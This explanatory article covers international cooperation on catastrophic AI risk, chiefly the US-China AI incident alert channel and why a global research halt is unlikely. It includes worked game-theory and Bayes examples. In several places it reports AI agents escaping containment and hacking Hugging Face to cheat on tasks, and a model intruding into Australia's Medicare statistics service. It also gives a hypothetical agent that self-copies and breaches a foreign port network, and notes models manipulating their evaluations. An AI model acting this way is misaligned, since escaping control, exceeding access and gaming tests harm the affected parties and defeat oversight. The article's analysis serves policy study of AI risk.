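# International government cooperation on catastrophic AI risk without a global research moratorium

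## Limited cooperation, and why a worldwide halt is thought unlikely

International cooperation on catastrophic AI risk means governments working together to prevent very large harm from artificial intelligence (AI). It ranges from sharing scientific findings to limiting what laboratories may build. The most sweeping proposal is a worldwide halt, in which states would stop a whole class of AI research until they know how to do it safely. More modestly, governments could let research continue and agree on one defined task, such as warning each other when an AI system causes a serious accident.

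During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November, as the Chinese state agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical on these points, and neither quoted passage contains any limit on research. The American version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". President Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, while most other writers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability.

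The agreement between the US and China is limited. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would warrant a message or what each side would tell the other. The Associated Press account in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working-level steps were important. Still, both governments accepted the agreement in the same week that Trump, at the United Nations, rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

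### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, for example from a biological or cyber attack that AI makes easier, or from AI systems that escape human control. Loss of control became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that pursue a task on their own) broke out of a contained environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Connor Martin describes the incident in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

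In limited cooperation, governments agree on one defined task while research continues. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, which did not require any laboratory to stop training models. A moratorium is a broader agreement to halt a whole class of AI research or development.

Scholars have no settled usage for "coordination", "collaboration" and "cooperation". Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and set their own definitions. Coordination is when several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and pursue them separately. Collaboration is when they pursue a shared goal jointly. Cooperation covers both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024,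 in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent about how to develop AI but undertook no joint work. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. On these definitions, the US-China incident channel was only a promise to collaborate at the summit, and will become collaboration once officials on both sides staff it and use it.

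### Kinds of limited cooperation

The kinds of limited cooperation differ mainly in how much a government must disclose and how much freedom of action it gives up. Ranked roughly on that basis, from least to most demanding, they are:

1. Shared scientific assessment. Governments sponsor a common account of what AI systems can do and where the dangers lie, and each remains free to ignore it. The United Nations backs an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling".
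2. Incident alerts. One government warns another of a serious event involving an AI system. It has to admit that something went wrong, possibly at one of its own companies, and to decide quickly what is serious enough to report.
3. Exchange of test methods. Governments show each other how they measure dangerous abilities. This costs little for some abilities and a good deal for others, since tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons draw on information that states guard closely.
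4. Joint evaluation. Institutes of several governments design, run or score a test of AI models together. Their staff have to agree on procedures, and at least one side usually has to give access to a model.
5. Common thresholds. Governments name a level of measured ability at which an agreed duty begins. The duty may be as light as a telephone call or as heavy as suspending work.
6. Inspected limits. Governments accept a cap on some defined practice and let others check that they observe it. An older military parallel is the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory with standardized sensors. The country under observation may inspect the aircraft first.

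Governments need not adopt these measures in order. Two friendly states may run joint evaluations for years without a formal alert line, and a threshold that triggers only a meeting is less demanding than a joint test of a model's knowledge of pathogens. Still, the ranking shows where cooperation begins to affect the research itself. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three things that safe development needs: safety progress (the ability to build more capable systems safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). Assessments, alerts, test methods and joint evaluations support safety progress and risk evaluation. Inspected limits are designed to restrain capability, while thresholds restrain it only if the duty attached to them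 does.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a proposal that is close to a moratorium. Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering, proposes that rival governments agree in advance on warning signs. These could include rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI performs by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. If the signs indicated that danger was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps of development would slow or pause. This is limited cooperation in the sense used here because most research would continue, but it would no longer qualify if the list of specified steps grew long enough.

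### Calls for a halt

The best-known call for a halt is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. It asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Developers went on to train much stronger ones. In October 2025 the institute published a statement supporting a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The magazine Reason reported that November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, and a US law could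 not by itself stop laboratories in other countries, such as China.

Also in September 2026, Aguirre, the institute's president, called on every country to stop developing the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. He welcomed other leaders' calls for slower development and coordination, but wanted binding measures, including licences and barring unsafe companies from national markets. Some advocates of a halt think that anything less is too weak to matter.

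In 2026, people inside the companies began to ask for restraint, though generally not for a halt. In June, Anthropic wrote that it wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily suspend frontier work. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes this passage and disputes it. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement does not ask for a stop or a pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slower growth in capabilities, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Global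 coordination comes third in his plan, after independent evaluators inside each company and joint standards among companies in democracies, and he proposes it only "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei also thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from that year's models about how stronger ones go wrong. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He and the advocates of a halt therefore disagree less than they did, and their remaining differences are over how much to slow down, for how long, and who must go first.

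### Why few expect a worldwide halt

The reason given most often is rivalry. Wagman argues that if American laboratories slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the United States could lose a strategic advantage in what may be the most consequential technology of the century. China faces the same problem if it suspects American laboratories of continuing in secret. Restraint is rational for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is also bound, and the two do not trust each other. Fortune (2026) notes that the belief that a pause would give China the lead is an old one. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for this reason. A halt without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

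Confidence in compliance would have to come from verification, which is difficult. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and would settle for making cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that complying is the better option. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites one expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

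In the interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin, who used to help run the US Treasury's screening of foreign investments, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as similarly unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the other would not exploit it. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay his company's sale. AI stocks fell in the week of Amodei's essay. Martin also cites a projection that AI investment could account for as much as 2.5 percent of US economic output in the following year, which gives any government a reason to hesitate before ordering a halt.

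He also reports a fatalistic view in the industry that an indefinite pause is impractical because somebody will eventually invent the technology if it is possible. This argument counts against a permanent ban, but not against a pause of a year or two, and the belief that restraint is futile can become self-fulfilling if enough executives hold it. The rivalry argument applies to short pauses too, because a country can lose its lead during one.

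The Internet Governance Project, a research group, disputes the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. A government that shares this view has no reason to accept a halt, even if compliance could be reliably verified.

None of this makes a halt impossible. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), written in March, suggests that rapid progress toward global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. The Hugging Face incident a few months later was followed by speeches, declarations and the US-China channel, but no halt. The incident did too little damage, however, to be a good test of the Chatham House view. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before the summit, was similarly hedged, since the second half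 of its title warned against counting the two leaders out.

Public opinion is a relatively small obstacle. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the survey Ortutay and Sanders report on, found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, which is the president's main reason for refusing to slow down.

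But many people who want slower AI development do not want it to stop. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards, even if they slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

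These figures measure what people in one country want from their own companies, not what anyone expects governments to agree on. The expectation that there will be no worldwide halt therefore rests on the declared positions of governments and firms and on analysts' judgment, rather than on any survey of forecasters.

### A worked example

A simple model from game theory shows why alerts might hold between rivals where a halt would not. Two governments have made an agreement, and in every round (a year, say) each decides whether to keep it or to cheat. Four payoffs describe what a government can get in a round:

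- T, the temptation, is what it gains by cheating while the other keeps the agreement.
- R, the reward, is what each gets when both keep it.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets when both cheat.
- S is what it gets by keeping the agreement while the other cheats.

T is the largest, followed by R, then P, then S. A single round is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both keep the agreement. Repetition can change the result because a government that cheats now can lose future payoffs. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government puts on the future, so that a payoff in the next round is worth w times the same payoff today, and one in the round after that is worth w² times. Suppose each government keeps the agreement until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round.

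A government that always keeps the agreement then gets R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). One that cheats gets T now and P in every later round, or T + wP/(1 − w). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount a cheater loses in each later round. The larger the immediate gain compared with the later loss, the more a government must care about the future. S does not appear because it is the payoff for being cheated, and the calculation concerns a government deciding whether to cheat.

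The numbers below are invented. They are based on a guess that secret research during a halt would bring a large advantage, whereas hiding an accident mostly avoids embarrassment.

| Agreement | T | R | P | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to research | 10 | 3 | 1 | 7/9, about 0.78 |
| Mutual alerts | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/3, about 0.33 |

If two governments value next year half as much as this one (w = 0.5), complying with the halt is worth 6 in total and cheating is worth 11, so the halt collapses. With alerts, complying is worth 4 and cheating is worth 3, so the arrangement survives.

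When w is high enough, the formula shows that cooperation can last, but not that it will start. If each side expects the other to cheat, cheating remains the sensible choice. A government unsure of its rival therefore has to consider how much it would lose by being the only honest party, which depends on S. The model also leaves out third countries and treats each country as a single player, although in practice companies do the research and may not tell their governments everything.

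It also assumes that each side detects cheating immediately. If detection takes k rounds, the cheater collects T in each of those rounds, and the weight needed rises to the k-th root of its earlier value, which can reverse the ranking. A large training run might show up in purchases of chips and electricity, while a government could hide an embarrassing accident for years. If it took one round to detect a broken halt and five to detect a concealed incident, alerts would need a weight of about 0.80, slightly more than the halt.

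The most serious omission is that cheating on a halt, unlike concealing an accident, could give a government so decisive a lead that it would no longer fear punishment. Suppose that cheating has a probability d of producing a lead that gives the cheater 10 in every later round instead of 1. Its average later payoff is then 1 + 9d. If d is 10 percent, the weight that governments must give to later rounds for the halt to hold rises from 0.78 to about 0.86. If d is two in nine, or about 22 percent, the average later payoff equals the 3 that mutual restraint would bring, and no weight below 1 can sustain the halt.

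## The case for limited agreements between rivals: the United States and China

A frontier model that goes wrong in one country can do damage in the other, and one country can warn the other without either having to slow its research. These two points make up most of the case for starting with the United States and China. The case does not require the two countries to trust each other or to agree on how dangerous AI will become.

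The two governments also have authority over most of the systems in question. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on what the two sides discussed, reports that in September 2026 American models held the first six places on LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers, and Chinese models held seven or eight of the first twenty. Models from both countries are also used abroad. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, American models handled 76 percent of the traffic in September 2025. A year later Chinese models handled about three times as much as American ones. OpenRouter is only one marketplace and a poor guide to total use, but a serious flaw in a popular Chinese model would clearly affect users outside China.

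### Shared exposure

An accident at OpenAI in June 2026 illustrates the problem. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia is an American ally, but if the server had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or an intelligence operation, and they might not have been able to tell from the traces on the server.

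The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing has likewise argued that when major powers deeply distrust each other, one could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. It also argues that neither country gains if AI lets small groups misuse biology in ways that once required a state laboratory. That danger comes from third parties, so even governments that expect the worst of each other have a reason to exchange warnings about it.

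CNN reported on 18 September 2026, in a story relayed by Huxiu, that an American military intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, during the conflict between the United States and Iran. According to the resulting report, the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Huxiu suggests that the scare led to the alert channel, since talks opened two days after CNN's report. But officials had been planning September talks on AI since at least July. Neither government has linked the incident to the channel, so the story is better evidence of the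 risk than of why the two sides negotiated.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), the Tsinghua center's deputy director, concludes that the two countries should cooperate on specific problems while they compete. An alert suits this approach well because it transfers no chips, discloses no training methods, and lets the company concerned resume work the next morning. When President Trump accepted the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and he evidently saw no conflict between the two positions.

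Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, is more cautious. She told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but both also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Analysts in the same report disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is. Neither point much weakens the argument for alerts, because they are among the least aggressive actions available and would be useful for accidents far short of catastrophe.

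The American government's own reason for talking is a weaker part of the case. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led on the subject, said that the United States could hold these talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). That reason might not hold if the United States fell behind. The case for alerts should still hold, because a country that is behind is just as exposed to accidents as one that is ahead.

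### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. They later agreed to arrange a second round, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported, but it did not take place. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that more than two years had passed without an official AI dialogue, a period in which the models changed almost beyond recognition.

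Biden and Xi did reach one agreement in the meantime, a November 2024 statement on maintaining human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers only that decision and leaves open how far AI may be used in the systems that inform it, such as early warning. The Center for International Security and Strategy considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and recommends that the two sides look for red lines both can accept, but they have not published any.

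During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Bessent spoke of a coming "protocol" on AI safety. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the Trump administration's first such talks would take place before Xi's visit to Washington.

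The talks took place on 20 September at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that qualify as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and that Greer kept chip export controls out of the talks. Li confirmed that AI had come up and called the talks "not bad". The Chinese readout listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal, and by the next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

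It accepted within the week. The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council followed on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* contains both texts, which are so similar that the few differences are probably deliberate.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
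| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alert channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz reported that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not mention this. The American term covers all AI, so the different name probably does not affect which incidents the channel covers. More important, the American text describes the dialogue as already existing, while both texts describe the channel as something the two governments had agreed to establish. Both also refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the New York talks were the first, as China's commerce ministry had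 already described them on 24 September.

The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work is separate from the AI safety channel, and nobody has explained publicly which line an official should use when an AI accident looks like an attack.

### Shenzhen and the November session

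Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Besides the direct alert line, he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries, according to the Reuters report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) in The Straits Times. China's public summary of the agreement did not include testing before release, so that item appears to have been an American hope.

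Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for stronger communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

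Bessent's wording varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A rule about any decision would cover a single drone choosing a target, while a rule about major actions would not, and would restrict little that commanders now do. The Chinese account doesn't mention a military understanding. Both governments included the nuclear statement in their own summaries in November 2024, whereas the Shenzhen understanding so far depends on the word of one participant. If it holds, it would be broader than the nuclear statement, but it is much less firmly documented.

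It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a session or its results. Huxiu reported in September that it would take place in Shenzhen, but EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date for it. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, Gilad Abiri still described the dialogue as set for November in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion piece on what it should discuss next.

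Officials may have met without publicity, or the session may have been postponed. Alternatively, both governments may count the presidents' conversation as the session, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. If so, the session was only part of a meeting that also had to cover Taiwan, trade and narcotics, and the presidents are very unlikely to have settled the details of an alert system. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

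### How Chinese officials describe the risk

Xi has used nearly the same words about AI at each recent meeting. In Washington he said that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep its development "always under human control", and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. The phrase does not commit China to any specific action. Still, Xi's use of it means that Chinese officials can safely raise loss of control, which some Western officials treat as speculative.

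In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further in an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qiushi essays guide party members' thinking but do not bind ministries. Still, this one makes it harder to argue that Beijing regards talk of catastrophe as an American trick to slow China down.

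Chinese and American officials disagree about where to deal with the risk. At a press briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter said that China had long favoured a comprehensive, multilateral approach while the United States preferred one limited to safety and alerts, and that the new mechanism looked more like the American idea. Asked whether China was changing its position, Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He neither conceded the reporter's point nor disputed the description of the mechanism. China seems to treat the bilateral channel as a supplement, while the United States treats it as close to all it wants.

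In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a detailed agenda for the November talks, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Its writer had spoken to people on the Chinese negotiating side, who said the two governments had left the specifics for November because time was very short in September. The article says the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to report. The talks should also let more countries be heard. The reporting rules go beyond Bessent's proposal, since consequences for failing to report would make reporting mandatory rather than voluntary.

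Not everyone in China thinks the effort is worthwhile. A critic named Chen, whom Asia Times quoted in July 2026, argued that the United States wanted to gain as much as possible politically while giving up as little as possible, would not compromise on technology or export controls, and was using the talks to promote global rules that would permanently disadvantage other countries. Chen expected American policy to harden after the November midterm elections. Chen has been right about export controls. Washington kept chip controls out of the talks, and the Commerce Department tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Yet China went ahead with the September talks twelve days after American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and Xi spoke no less warmly about AI safety in November. The alert channel has so far survived the dispute over technology,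 perhaps because it requires so little of either side.

### What a working incident channel needs

Suppose that on a Friday night an AI agent being tested by an American company escapes its test environment, copies itself to rented servers and enters the network of a Chinese port. The port's engineers see an intrusion from American machines. To be useful, an alert would have to reach the right people in Beijing before they decide what the intrusion means, which requires several things to be in place beforehand.

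The first is a definition of a reportable event. An escaped agent is an easy case, but a criminal using a model to attack a hospital is harder, because no developer lost control. The Chinese cargo ship incident is also harder, because the model ran as intended but produced a false report that soldiers believed. A definition limited to loss of control would leave that incident out, even though it came closer to an armed clash than any escaped agent has. American officials would also have had good reason to hide it from Beijing.

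The two governments would also need a threshold for which events warrant a call. Huxiu cites a count by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026 alone. A channel that carried all of them would handle about ten messages a day, and its staff would soon stop reading them. The September proposal would set the threshold at national security events, but Huxiu notes that the question of who decides whether an event qualifies is unresolved. China wants reciprocity and objects to a definition that one side controls. The threshold is also hard to apply in practice, because the sender knows what caused the accident but may not know how much harm it has done abroad, while the receiver sees the harm without the cause. In the port example, American officials would act too late if they waited for proof of serious damage. They would do better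 to report any escaped system that could reach the other country's networks, whatever it had done so far, and to let either side start contact by asking a question.

The company has to know which office to call, and that office needs staff on duty at all hours who understand the technical report and have the authority to send a message to a foreign power. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that this will be a serious obstacle, because neither government has an arrangement that combines the capacity to evaluate models with national security authority and access to the top leadership. Treasury has led for the United States so far. It is an unusual place for a duty desk that handles escaped software, although it does have the relationship with He Lifeng.

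Each government would also need to verify that the other's messages are genuine, because AI can imitate an official's voice and writing, and an AI agent that has broken into a network might be able to send messages from it. This would require codes or a dedicated line, plus a second channel for confirming anything that could lead to military action.

A time limit on reporting incidents forces governments to send an early, incomplete message, which is usually the right kind. Without a limit, notification can take months. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that OpenAI's model entered the Australian system in June, but the Australian government learned of it in September. Governments can tell each other only what they know, so any time limit on them needs a shorter one on companies, under each country's own law.

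The receiver should be required to reply, even if only to confirm that the message has arrived and that no retaliation is under way. Without a reply, the sender cannot tell whether the warning worked and may start preparing for retaliation.

Finally, both sides need some protection for the information they disclose. Beijing would learn from a warning about the port that a certain American model can escape a certain kind of containment, and perhaps how. The Chinese government could use this to attack, to embarrass the company or to justify a ban. The two sides could promise to use alerts only for containing the incident, but neither could easily prove a breach. It is safer to share little detail. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested beginning with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. An alert could give the affected addresses,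 the time and a way to block the agent, and leave out how the model works.

Most of this is missing from the public record as of early December 2026. The governments may have settled more in private.

| Element | Public so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The channel itself | Both governments agreed to establish one | Public, but no sign that it operates |
| Definition of an event | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents"; Bessent speaks of serious incidents involving a country's models | Missing |
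| Threshold | American proposal of national security events; no published Chinese answer | Missing |
| Named staff | No office or official on either side | Missing |
| Authentication | Nothing | Missing |
| Time limit | Bessent expects swift notice, without a figure | Missing |
| Duty to reply | Nothing | Missing |
| Protection of disclosures | Nothing | Missing |

### How much an alert can tell the receiver

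A short calculation with invented numbers shows why these details affect whether the channel does any good. Suppose Chinese officials find the agent in the port and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that the Americans would send an alert in time after 80 percent of real accidents, and would send a false alert as cover after 20 percent of real attacks.

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance of an attack given an alert is

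(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

The alert lowers the officials' estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 20 percent. If no alert comes, their estimate rises to 80 percent, because an honest government would probably have called.

Suppose instead that the company is slow to tell its government, so that a timely alert follows only 30 percent of accidents. An alert then lowers the chance of an attack only to 40 percent, and silence raises it only to about 53 percent, so the channel is nearly useless. It becomes dangerous if the Chinese officials do not know how slow the Americans are. They will interpret silence as if the channel worked well and put the chance of an attack at 80 percent instead of about 53, which leaves them worse off than if they had no channel.

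### Whether talks without thresholds are only symbolic

Critics therefore have a more serious objection to the September agreement than that it is empty. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cited Cold War crisis contacts as an example of what such a line can be, but argued that the United States and China have not agreed on which incidents call for a warning or what each side should do after one. One side could still misread a technical failure as an attack, which is the error the channel is meant to prevent. Abiri objects in Caixin that alerts help only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the next subject for talks should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

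Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) reply to the first kind of doubt in *Before the first AI crisis*, which the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, published on the day the Washington summit ended. They argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. The calculation above suggests why this could help even without an agreed threshold. An alert is informative when the receiver knows how often the sender reports honestly and how quickly, and officials can learn this only from experience. Routine test messages would show how long a reply takes. Some Chinese scholars have proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI-related scenarios, which would reveal cases where one side expected a call and the other saw no reason to make one. Negotiators could agree on a threshold more easily through such exercises than by negotiating over definitions, because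 they would have examples to work from.

The record only partly supports this reply. After Geneva the two governments agreed to meet again, but they then held no official AI talks for more than two years, a period that included a change of administration and rapid progress in AI. An agreement to talk therefore does not by itself lead to regular talks. The presidents have met three times in 2026, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent told his New York audience American and Chinese leaders had never before met face to face so often in one year. But the presidents would not handle the alerts themselves. The contact that Kelly and colleagues recommend would have to include the officials who would, and neither government has yet said who they are.

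## The case for starting with willing governments

Most governments are not included in direct communication between Washington and Beijing. Even with a perfect US-China alert system, Australia would not have been informed about the OpenAI model that entered its Medicare statistics service in June 2026. Several governments in this position argue that those ready to act should agree on testing and reporting rules now, follow them among themselves, and let other governments join later.

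The argument for starting with willing governments is that they can agree on stronger terms and act sooner. If every government has to agree, the least willing one decides how strong the text can be. Chatham House sees this danger in the United Nations' consensus process, which critics have blamed for weakening the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology. Speed matters because AI agents are already breaking into other people's servers. A reporting procedure that ten countries use is easier to join than one that nearly two hundred are still negotiating.

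### What four summits produced

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023. None led to a binding agreement.

| Summit | What the signatories agreed | Who declined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union would identify shared risks from frontier AI, study them together and write their own policies | No major AI power; the United States and China both signed |
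| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU would work toward common thresholds for severe risk; 16 companies would publish safety frameworks and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits they had set | China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries endorsed principles for open, inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain |
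| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed voluntary cooperation on access to AI, skills and trustworthy systems | No major AI power |

The most specific safety promises came from Seoul, where the signatories included companies but not China. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley Park and in New Delhi, but neither text required much of them. Supporters of smaller groups would expect this pattern, but four meetings are a small sample, and the French and Indian hosts' decision to give investment and access more room than catastrophic risk could also explain it. A smaller group did not guarantee progress either. The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals for common thresholds ready for Paris, but the Paris statement contains none.

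The group of willing governments also keeps changing. Britain hosted the first summit but refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 because it thought the text didn't adequately address national security and global governance. It had not joined the Call for Control when that was published in September 2026, but it signed a new Paris text seven weeks later.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met on AI, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders or ministers of 20 countries had signed by then, as had Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Norway's prime minister heads the list, which includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day 21 countries had signed, but not the United States,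 China, Britain, France, Japan or India, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The statement stayed open for endorsement, so the number may have grown.

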